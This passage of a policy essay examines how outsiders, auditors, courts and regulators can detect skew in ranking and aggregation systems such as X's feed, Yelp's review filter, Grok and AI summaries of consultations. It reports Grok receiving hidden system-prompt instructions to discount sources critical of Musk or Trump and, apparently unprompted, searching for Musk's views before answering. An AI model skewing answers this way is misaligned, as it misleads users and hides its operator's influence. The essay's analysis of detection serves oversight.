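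The public can also check view counts, but these can't show whether a jump came from the algorithm or from the news. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found in 2024 that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238% after 13 July of that year, and suggested that X might have changed its algorithm. But that was also the day somebody shot Donald Trump at a rally and Musk endorsed him, so people had an obvious reason to take more interest in Musk.

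A small boost is also hard to detect from view counts. A thousandfold boost would stand out in a single post. But suppose X raised an account's views by 5%, and about two thirds of the account's posts ordinarily get between 0.37 and 2.7 times its typical number of views. A critic would then need about 6,600 posts from before the change and 6,600 from after it for an 80% chance of detecting the boost.

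### The feed's effect on politics

Researchers can avoid the problem of coincidental news by randomly assigning users to different feeds. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned about 5,000 American users to either X's ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on some issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Trump. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, probably because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards.

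This is strong evidence that the feed affected opinions, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed beforehand. Other studies suggest the lean is not new. Bekavac and Mayer cite Twitter's own research, which found that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. Twitter published that finding in 2021, a year before Musk bought the company, when few people suspected its managers of wanting to help the right. Another audit used newly created accounts and found a right-leaning bias in their default feeds before the 2024 presidential election.

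A measured effect does not prove intent, because a weight that doesn't depend on politics can still help one party. Suppose posts like A come mostly from one party and posts like B mostly from its rival, because the rival's supporters argue more. Raising the value of a reply from one like to ten likes would then move the rival's posts up. An experiment would measure the same effect whether the operator wanted to help the rival or only to keep people on the site longer.

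Researchers can combine code and experiments to find the cause of a lean. With the model and a sample of users' histories, they could rerun the ranking with a lower reply weight and see whether the lean disappeared. If it did, they would know which decision to ask about. To learn why X made that decision, they would still need internal messages or testimony, which French prosecutors and the European Commission are better placed to obtain.

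### Yelp's filter and its advertisers

Business owners have long suspected that Yelp, a review website, hides bad reviews of companies that buy its advertising. Yelp keeps its filter's rules secret, but it moves rejected reviews to a separate page instead of deleting them, so anyone can see which reviews the filter rejected.

Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas used this in *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016), a study of fake reviews, to test whether Yelp favoured its advertisers. They collected 316,415 reviews of 3,625 restaurants in the Boston area. Yelp had filtered 50,486 of the reviews, or 16%. If it favoured advertisers, it should have filtered more of their one-star reviews or fewer of their five-star reviews than it did for other restaurants. Luca and Zervas found no statistically significant difference in either.

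This is fairly good evidence against a large bias but not a small one. If Yelp filtered 16% of other restaurants' one-star reviews and 20% of its advertisers', researchers would need about 1,440 one-star reviews for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the advertisers' rate were only 17%, researchers would need about 21,600 for each group.

Equal removal rates could also hide favouritism if advertisers bought more fake reviews. Suppose 24% of advertisers' five-star reviews were fake, compared with 16% of other restaurants'. A filter that removed 16% of each group's five-star reviews would leave up a third of the advertisers' fakes. To rule this out, researchers would need another way to identify fakes, such as records from firms that sell them.

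The test was possible because Yelp displayed its filter's decisions. IMDb publishes all the votes on a film but doesn't show which ones it discounts, so researchers doing a similar study there would have to infer the discounts from the published scores. Showing rejected reviews helps spammers by revealing which of theirs failed, but they would learn much more from the filter's code.

### Grok's hidden instructions

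A language model acts as an aggregator when somebody asks it what people think about an issue and it summarises the posts and articles it finds. The operator can influence the answer with a system prompt, which is instructions the model receives before the user's question. One sentence in the prompt can exclude a whole class of sources.

In February 2025, users asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, who spread the most misinformation on X. Grok displayed its reasoning, which mentioned an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had added the instruction without approval. The company removed the instruction.

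Outsiders found this instruction partly by luck, because it appeared in the displayed reasoning and concerned a question that many people were likely to ask. A subtler instruction, such as one to prefer official statistics on immigration, might never have attracted attention. The discovery also didn't show who wanted the change. Babuschkin's explanation may be true, but only xAI had the records to check it.

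In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed another unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Outsiders noticed the skew within hours because the claims were so out of place. If Grok had raised them only when users asked about South Africa, outsiders might have taken the skew for an ordinary political bias in the model.

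Publishing the prompts soon proved useful. In July, after Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, readers found a recent instruction in the public prompt not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted it. But xAI later also blamed a change elsewhere in its software, which had made old instructions active for about 16 hours. The published prompt therefore did not include all the instructions Grok had received.

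A skew can also come from the model itself. In the same month, the programmer Simon Willison asked the new Grok 4 whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and saw it search X for Musk's opinions. He found no instruction to do this in the prompt. xAI later explained that the model had identified xAI as its developer and so looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then added instructions to stop this. Willison could see the searches because Grok displayed them. If Grok had learned the same preference in training and needed no search, he would have seen only the answer.

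### Testing an AI summary of public opinion

Critics can test a summary more systematically if they have the responses it was based on. They could write 40 sensible prompts, run them on the responses with several language models, and see what the summaries have in common. Suppose all 40 summaries report that experts disagreed about regulation, but the official one does not. If the ministry had used a similar procedure, the chance that only its summary would omit the disagreement would be at most 1 in 41, or about 2.4%.

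Anyone could try this on the Canadian AI consultation, because the government published the responses. It would be a better test than counting keywords, since a language model can usually tell praise for a law from a complaint about it. But the result would depend on which prompts the critics considered sensible, so they should publish the prompts before running them. Even if the summary proved unusual, the critics would still not know what had caused the omission.

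If critics can use the ministry's tool, they can also try a swap test. They would make two sets of invented letters, identical except that 60% support a new road in one set and 60% oppose it in the other. A fair tool should treat the majority similarly in both summaries, whichever side it is on, and do the same for the minority. If it describes opposition as "some concerns" even when opponents are the majority, the tool favours the road. The critics would have to repeat the test many times, because a language model can word two summaries of the same letters differently.

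The swap test checks the tool for bias without revealing its prompt, so a ministry worried about gaming could still allow it. Lobbyists could use the same access to learn which phrases get their letters the most attention, but the ministry could prevent this by opening the tool to critics only after the consultation closes.

### What each kind of skew requires

Outsiders have the best chance of finding a skew when it is large, affects many people and leaves them something to compare.

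| Skew | What outsiders can do without the whole rule | What else they would need |
|---|---|---|
| The feed favours one party overall | Measure it by randomly assigning users to feeds | The model and weights, to find the cause |
| A filter favours advertisers | Compare rejection rates, if the operator shows what it rejected | Independent evidence of which reviews were fake |
| A prompt excludes certain sources | Notice strange answers, or find the instruction if it leaks | The full prompt and a log of changes |
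| A summary leaves out a common view | Summarise the published responses again | The inputs, if the operator hasn't published them, and the drafts |
| One customer gets a small boost | Very little | The weights, the model and logs of the scores |
| The operator chose a fair-looking rule to help a friend | Measure who benefits | Internal messages or an insider |

Publishing the weights would help reveal the small boost only if the operator applied it through the weights. X multiplies each weight by a probability that its model predicts, so an operator could get the same result by training the model to overestimate how many people will like a customer's posts. With X's logs, an auditor could compare the predictions with what users did. If the model predicted that 10% of users would like one customer's posts and only 5% did, while its predictions for other accounts were accurate, the auditor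 would have found the boost. The public can't make this comparison because it sees how many people liked a post but not the model's predictions.

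## Can regulators, courts and auditors see what the public cannot?

A regulator or a court can demand the weights, logs and internal messages that outsiders usually lack. The European Union has been trying to do this with large platforms since 2023 under the Digital Services Act.

### What the Digital Services Act lets examiners see

The Act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They cover how X ranks posts and how AliExpress ranks products, but not how a ministry summarises a consultation. Three kinds of examiner can see material that these companies keep from the public.

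| Examiner | What the company must provide | How the company can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent auditor, whom the company hires every year | Access to relevant data and premises, and answers to questions | It can cut confidential or security-sensitive passages from the published report, but regulators get the full version |
| Vetted researcher studying a risk to society | Internal data that a national regulator requests for the researcher | It can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken security |
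| European Commission | Explanations of its algorithms, and access to them and to its databases | It can challenge the Commission's decisions in court |

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act, and up to 1% for supplying false or incomplete information.

Under the EU's older regulation on rankings, the operator is the first to decide which details would help people cheat. The Digital Services Act gives that decision to the national regulator when researchers request data. A platform that objects to a request must propose another way of providing the data, and the regulator then rules on it.

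This process can take nearly five months before any mediation. The regulator has 80 working days to vet an application and send the request to the platform, and an objection can add another 30 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver*. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide to the Irish procedure, says a company may have to go to court if it thinks the researcher isn't entitled to any data.

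None of these examiners is specifically tasked with rerunning a ranking to check the result. The Act mainly addresses illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and the protection of minors. A platform that gave one customer's posts a small boost might well pass its audit.

### Two rounds of audits

Nineteen providers published their first audit reports at the end of 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors used techniques from financial auditing, such as reading documents, interviewing managers and inspecting samples of code. These techniques work well for systems that change little from month to month, such as payroll. A feed's model keeps learning from new data while its operator runs experiments on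 it, so a check on one day is weak evidence of how the feed will work the next day.

The Act requires platforms that offer several ways of ranking content to let users switch between them. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the options had an effect, but didn't report its size. Facebook and Instagram's auditors confirmed that users could find and change the option. TikTok's auditor, KPMG, said it couldn't tell whether the options had worked throughout the year, because it lacked evidence about all the changes to the recommender system.

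KPMG's admission counted against TikTok, while YouTube's auditors reached a positive conclusion without publishing supporting figures. Solarova and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere in the four reports. This gives platforms a reason to prefer auditors who say little about gaps in their evidence. But there are only four reports, from two accounting firms, so the difference might just reflect how each firm writes. Solarova and colleagues also read only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may contain better tests.

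The admission is still the most informative sentence in the four reports for anyone worried about skewing, because KPMG had a legal right to inspect TikTok but could not reconstruct what the rule had been over the previous year.

Auditors gave more favourable opinions in the second round. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, citing KPMG, puts fully positive opinions at 79%, up from 72%, and negative ones at 6%, down from 11%. The platforms may have fixed some problems, or the auditors may have become more lenient. Each year's percentages add up to 100 once "positive with comments" is included, so they apparently leave out the cases in which an auditor gave no opinion, including some of the most important ones.

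### How X replaced a critical auditor

In the first round of audits, X hired FTI Consulting. The Commission was already investigating X, and the accounting industry's European Contact Group had advised auditors to withhold their opinion on many of the duties under investigation, but FTI gave its opinion anyway. According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, FTI was the only auditor in that round to reach negative conclusions about how a platform managed risks to society.

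FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system contributed to those risks. X also claimed to have separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but failed to produce that assessment. It refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these points, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO gave no opinion on matters the Commission was investigating.

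Companies can have innocent reasons to change auditors, and some European rules on financial audits require it periodically. The Contact Group's advice also has a sensible justification, since the Commission may hold evidence that an auditor hasn't seen. But among the 19, only X and AliExpress changed auditors, and X could predict from the Contact Group's guidance what BDO would do. Nobody outside X has shown why it changed.

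The Act tries to keep auditors independent. An auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result, can't have sold the platform related services in the previous year, and can't audit it for more than ten years in a row. These rules prevent crude bribery, but an auditor can still hope to be hired again, and it has the most to gain in its first year, when nine more are possible. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* notes that KPMG, Deloitte and EY did almost all the first audits and that many of these firms already had relationships with the platforms.

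If the regulator chose the auditor and billed the platform, most of this incentive would disappear. The auditor might then worry about pleasing the regulator instead, but a regulator has less reason to want a skewed ranking hidden.

### What researchers have received

Researchers have been able to request internal data since October 2025. By May 2026 they had filed almost 50 requests but received no data, according to a Commission official cited in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). The official said national regulators were getting closer to approving the first requests. Some delay is normal in a new procedure, but researchers had not yet been able to use this one to detect anything.

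The Act also gives researchers a right to public data, such as posts and view counts, in a form that software can analyse. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, tested whether Instagram and TikTok provide this data in full. They ran fake accounts on both platforms during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, saved everything the platforms sent to those accounts, then asked the platforms' official research services for the same posts.

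Instagram's service excludes accounts with few followers, which alone removed 49% of the posts the fake accounts had seen. On TikTok, between 18% and 23% of posts became unavailable within weeks, and political posts disappeared about twice as often. TikTok's service supplied 32 of the 186 pieces of information the platform sends to a web browser with each post. Much of the missing information concerned the platforms' own decisions, including moderation labels and flags showing that a post had been pushed down the ranking.

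A researcher who relied on the official service could therefore study what users posted much more easily than what the platform did to those posts. If a platform pushed down one party's posts and later deleted many of them, both the posts and the ranking flags would be missing from the data. Privacy may justify some of the gaps, but it doesn't apply to the ranking flags. A person with 50 followers may not expect strangers to study their posts, and somebody who deletes a post usually wants it to stay deleted.

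### The fine on X

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 18 December 2023. In January 2025 it ordered X to keep internal documents about changes to its recommender system until the end of that year. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes this as the Commission's first decision that a company had broken the Act.

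The Commission fined X because it found that the paid blue checkmark deceived users, that the public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that X made public data too hard for researchers to get. The last finding accounted for €40 million of the fine. *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026) cites a volunteer record of applications to X in which no researcher had obtained direct access. X rejected some applicants outright and sent others repeated rounds of questions.

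The decision did not address whether X's feed was skewed. The Commission continued to investigate how X manages the risks from its recommender system, and in January 2026 it widened that inquiry to include X's switch to Grok-based ranking.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act, which includes free access to public data for researchers. A board of national regulators had found X's proposed audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission clarified several points and gave X a six-month deadline, which falls in January 2027, about 37 months after the proceedings began. An external audit will follow.

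Other cases have also been slow. By early December 2026 the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings of breaches of the Act but had fined only three firms, X, Temu and AliExpress, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Critics call the Commission hesitant. It replies that its decisions have to survive in court, and that it would rather improve the platforms than collect fines.

In one of those preliminary findings, in November 2026, the Commission accused TikTok of failing to assess how its recommendations can trap users in a stream of similar and harmful videos. *TikTok faces fine over algorithm that steers users toward harmful videos* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the investigation had been open for more than two years and that TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and to give more weight to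 users' explicitly stated preferences. This may well improve the feed, but it also means that an examiner is now influencing the weights, so the public has reason to watch how both the Commission and TikTok use that power.

### The French investigation of X

Unlike auditors, French prosecutors can search offices and tap phones. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the two complaints, both made on 12 January 2025, that led to their investigation of X. One came from Eric Bothorel, a member of parliament from President Macron's party, who alleged that recent changes to X's algorithm had reduced the diversity of voices and that Elon Musk had interfered personally. The other came from a cybersecurity director in the French civil service, who claimed that a major change to the algorithm had led to a surge of hateful political content.

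On 19 July 2025 the prosecutors sent X a formal request for its recommendation algorithm and offered a secure channel through which investigators would see it in confidence. People who favour confidential inspection recommend almost exactly this arrangement. X refused. It said the request also covered real-time data on its users' posts, which the prosecutors denied, and it called the investigation politically motivated.

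X also objected that the prosecutors wanted two researchers, David Chavalarias and Maziyar Panahi, to analyse the data, and said both had shown "open hostility" towards it. Panahi told Reuters that he was not involved in the investigation and that somebody had mentioned his name by mistake, according to ThePrint's *X says it won’t cooperate with ‘politically motivated’ French probe*.

The objection was convenient for X, but the general worry is reasonable. A hostile expert could search a large program for whatever looks worst and ignore the rest. Because the inspection is confidential, nobody else could correct the mistake. This is a good reason to demand different experts or have a second team repeat the analysis, but a much weaker reason to show the algorithm to nobody.

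The investigation grew in November 2025, when the prosecutors began examining Grok posts that cast doubt on whether the gas chambers at Auschwitz were used for murder. In January 2026 they added sexual deepfakes that Grok had generated of real people. On 3 February police searched X's offices in Paris. X denied wrongdoing and called the search "staged". The prosecutors invited Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, but neither attended.

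In May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). They asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step that comes before any trial. Their statement lists nine suspected offences, including falsifying the operation of a data processing system as an organised group, the offence under French law that covers the alleged manipulation of the algorithm. Issued 16 months after the complaints, the statement contains no finding about how the feed treated political posts.

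In late August the French press reported on a forthcoming book by Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office. According to *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026), she calls in the book for the judges to place Musk under formal investigation. Her office had already asked for that, and the judges will decide. But a prosecutor who publishes a book about an unfinished case makes it easier for X to argue that its examiners have already made up their minds.

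In August 2026, X published its ranking weights, 13 months after it refused to show its algorithm to the prosecutors in confidence. This suggests that secrecy mattered less to X than its refusal implied. The release can't settle the French case, because the complaints concern how the feed worked around January 2025. The judges would need the code, weights and logs from that time.

### When a company calls its rule a trade secret

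Courts can also examine a secret rule at the request of a single person it affected. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice set out how this should work in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but Dun & Bradstreet said that telling the person more would reveal a trade secret.

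The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not, because the customer could not use it. If a company believes the explanation contains a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. The Court ruled that a country may not decide this in advance, as Austria had done with a law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

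The ruling applies to some preference aggregators. Suppose a delivery company automatically dismisses couriers when their customer ratings, weighted by a secret formula, fall too low. A dismissed courier could probably demand an explanation, and the company could no longer refuse merely by citing trade secrets. Someone whose film review a website has discounted probably couldn't demand one, because the right covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects.

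Explanations can also reveal a rule bit by bit. If the company told one courier that an average of 4.6 would have been enough and told another that ratings from regular customers counted double, couriers who shared their answers would soon know much of the formula. Some might then ask their regular customers for high ratings. An authority that weighs each request separately may not notice how much the answers reveal together.

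This kind of check is also poorly suited to finding an overall skew. A thousand couriers could each receive a correct explanation without any of them learning that the formula treats one district worse than another. Somebody has to look at all the decisions together to detect that.

### What a regulator can learn from a limited explanation

A regulator that receives an entire model may still not understand it, since a modern model can have billions of parameters. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) ask what a regulator can achieve if it sees only a simple summary. In their main example, a lender builds a complicated credit score, and the regulator sees how strongly the score depends on a few chosen variables. The regulator can set conditions on that summary but not on anything the summary leaves out.

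If $x_S$ stands for the variables in the summary, the lender ends up using the score

$$\hat{f}(x) = x_S^{\top}\beta^{P} + r^{A}(x)$$

where the regulator dictates $\beta^{P}$, the effect of each summarised variable, and the lender chooses the remainder $r^{A}$ to suit itself. Blattner and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring manager who reports how a job applicant's score depends on having a degree. The company can then control the effect of the degree but not the effect of gaps in the applicant's career. If women have more gaps, the score can still put them at a disadvantage.

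The choice of variables therefore matters. A general summary covers the variables that best describe the model as a whole, while a targeted summary covers those most likely to reveal the conflict of interest that worries the regulator. Blattner and colleagues compared the two kinds of summary on American credit records, using a model with over 500 variables, trained on more than 200,000 borrowers. They measured how much more often the lender would approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants.

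| Regulation | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 |
| The lender must use a simple, fully transparent model | 3.5 |
| Complex model, general summary | 0.9 |
| Complex model, targeted summary | Close to 0 |

In this case, the simple, fully transparent model was less fair and considerably less accurate at predicting repayment than a complicated model overseen by a regulator who asked the right question.

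The same reasoning applies to a feed. Suppose a platform secretly multiplies the scores of its advertisers' posts by 1.2, and advertisers write 1% of all posts. If about two thirds of posts ordinarily score between 0.37 and 2.7 times the typical score, the boost accounts for only about 0.03% of the variation in scores (measured on a logarithmic scale). An honest list of the main factors would leave it out. But a regulator who asked how advertisers' posts score compared with other posts that have the same predicted reactions would see the 20% difference.

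As with proofs of particular properties, this depends on somebody knowing what to ask. The summary must also describe the real model. Solarova and colleagues cite research on TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. For 34% of the videos it showed these accounts, TikTok said it had chosen the video because the user had commented on similar ones. An examiner should therefore compute the summary from the operator's own system instead of accepting one the operator has written.

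Blattner and colleagues find that simple, public rules can be better when the operator's aims differ greatly from the public's, because the freedom that a complex model gives the operator can then do more harm than its accuracy does good. A government that deeply distrusts a platform might reasonably prefer a crude ranking that everybody can check.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In autumn 2026 two AI companies gave outside examiners unusually close access so that they could check the safety of AI models. The checks did not concern preference aggregation, but the terms of access are relevant to any confidential inspection.

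In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators*, it compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have narrower rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

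METR's position at Anthropic looks stronger in two ways. An examiner with an employee's access can follow up on something unexpected, while one with an agreed scope may have to ask permission first. A right to make only narrow redactions is also harder to abuse than a right to redact anything confidential, because a company can call most of its work confidential. OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage that a blind spot, or too friendly a relationship with the host, is less likely to affect all four organisations than a single one.

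People who spend months inside a company can see how it reached a decision, so they may find evidence of motive that code and data lack. But both companies chose their own examiners, as X did. A platform could invite evaluators on similar terms, then decline to renew the agreement after an awkward report.

### What makes a check faster

The frequency of audits strongly affects how soon the public learns of a skew. BDO's audit of X covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, according to X's *2025 BDO audit implementation report* (2025), and platforms published that round of audits in late November. If a skew began at a random moment in that period and the audit was certain to find it, the public would have learned of it about 10 months later, on average. That is barely within the 10.5-month limit in the earlier invented example comparing secrecy with publication. If each yearly audit had only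 an even chance of finding the skew, the average would be 22 months.

If an examiner checked every month and reported at once, a one in ten chance of detecting a problem at each check would be enough to find it in about nine and a half months on average. This assumes that the checks are independent. An examiner who repeats the same inadequate test will keep missing the same problem, so the tests should vary.

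Examiners also lose time when evidence is missing. A complete log of changes, with a published commitment to each version, would have let TikTok's auditor and the French judges start with the analysis. The Commission's order to X to keep its documents began in January 2025, so it helped only with changes made after that. A permanent duty would also cover the months before anyone becomes suspicious.

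Regulators should penalize operators for delay. When X refused the French request in July 2025, it lost little at first and gained months in which nobody outside the company could test its algorithm. The Digital Services Act allows daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until it complies with certain orders. A regulator that used them promptly would make it cheaper for a company to hand over its algorithm first and argue about the experts afterwards.

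Finally, an examiner needs to be hard to remove and should publish enough for others to notice problems. FTI lost its role at X, but its report was already public. Anyone could compare it with the report from BDO, the new auditor, and see which questions BDO had left unanswered.
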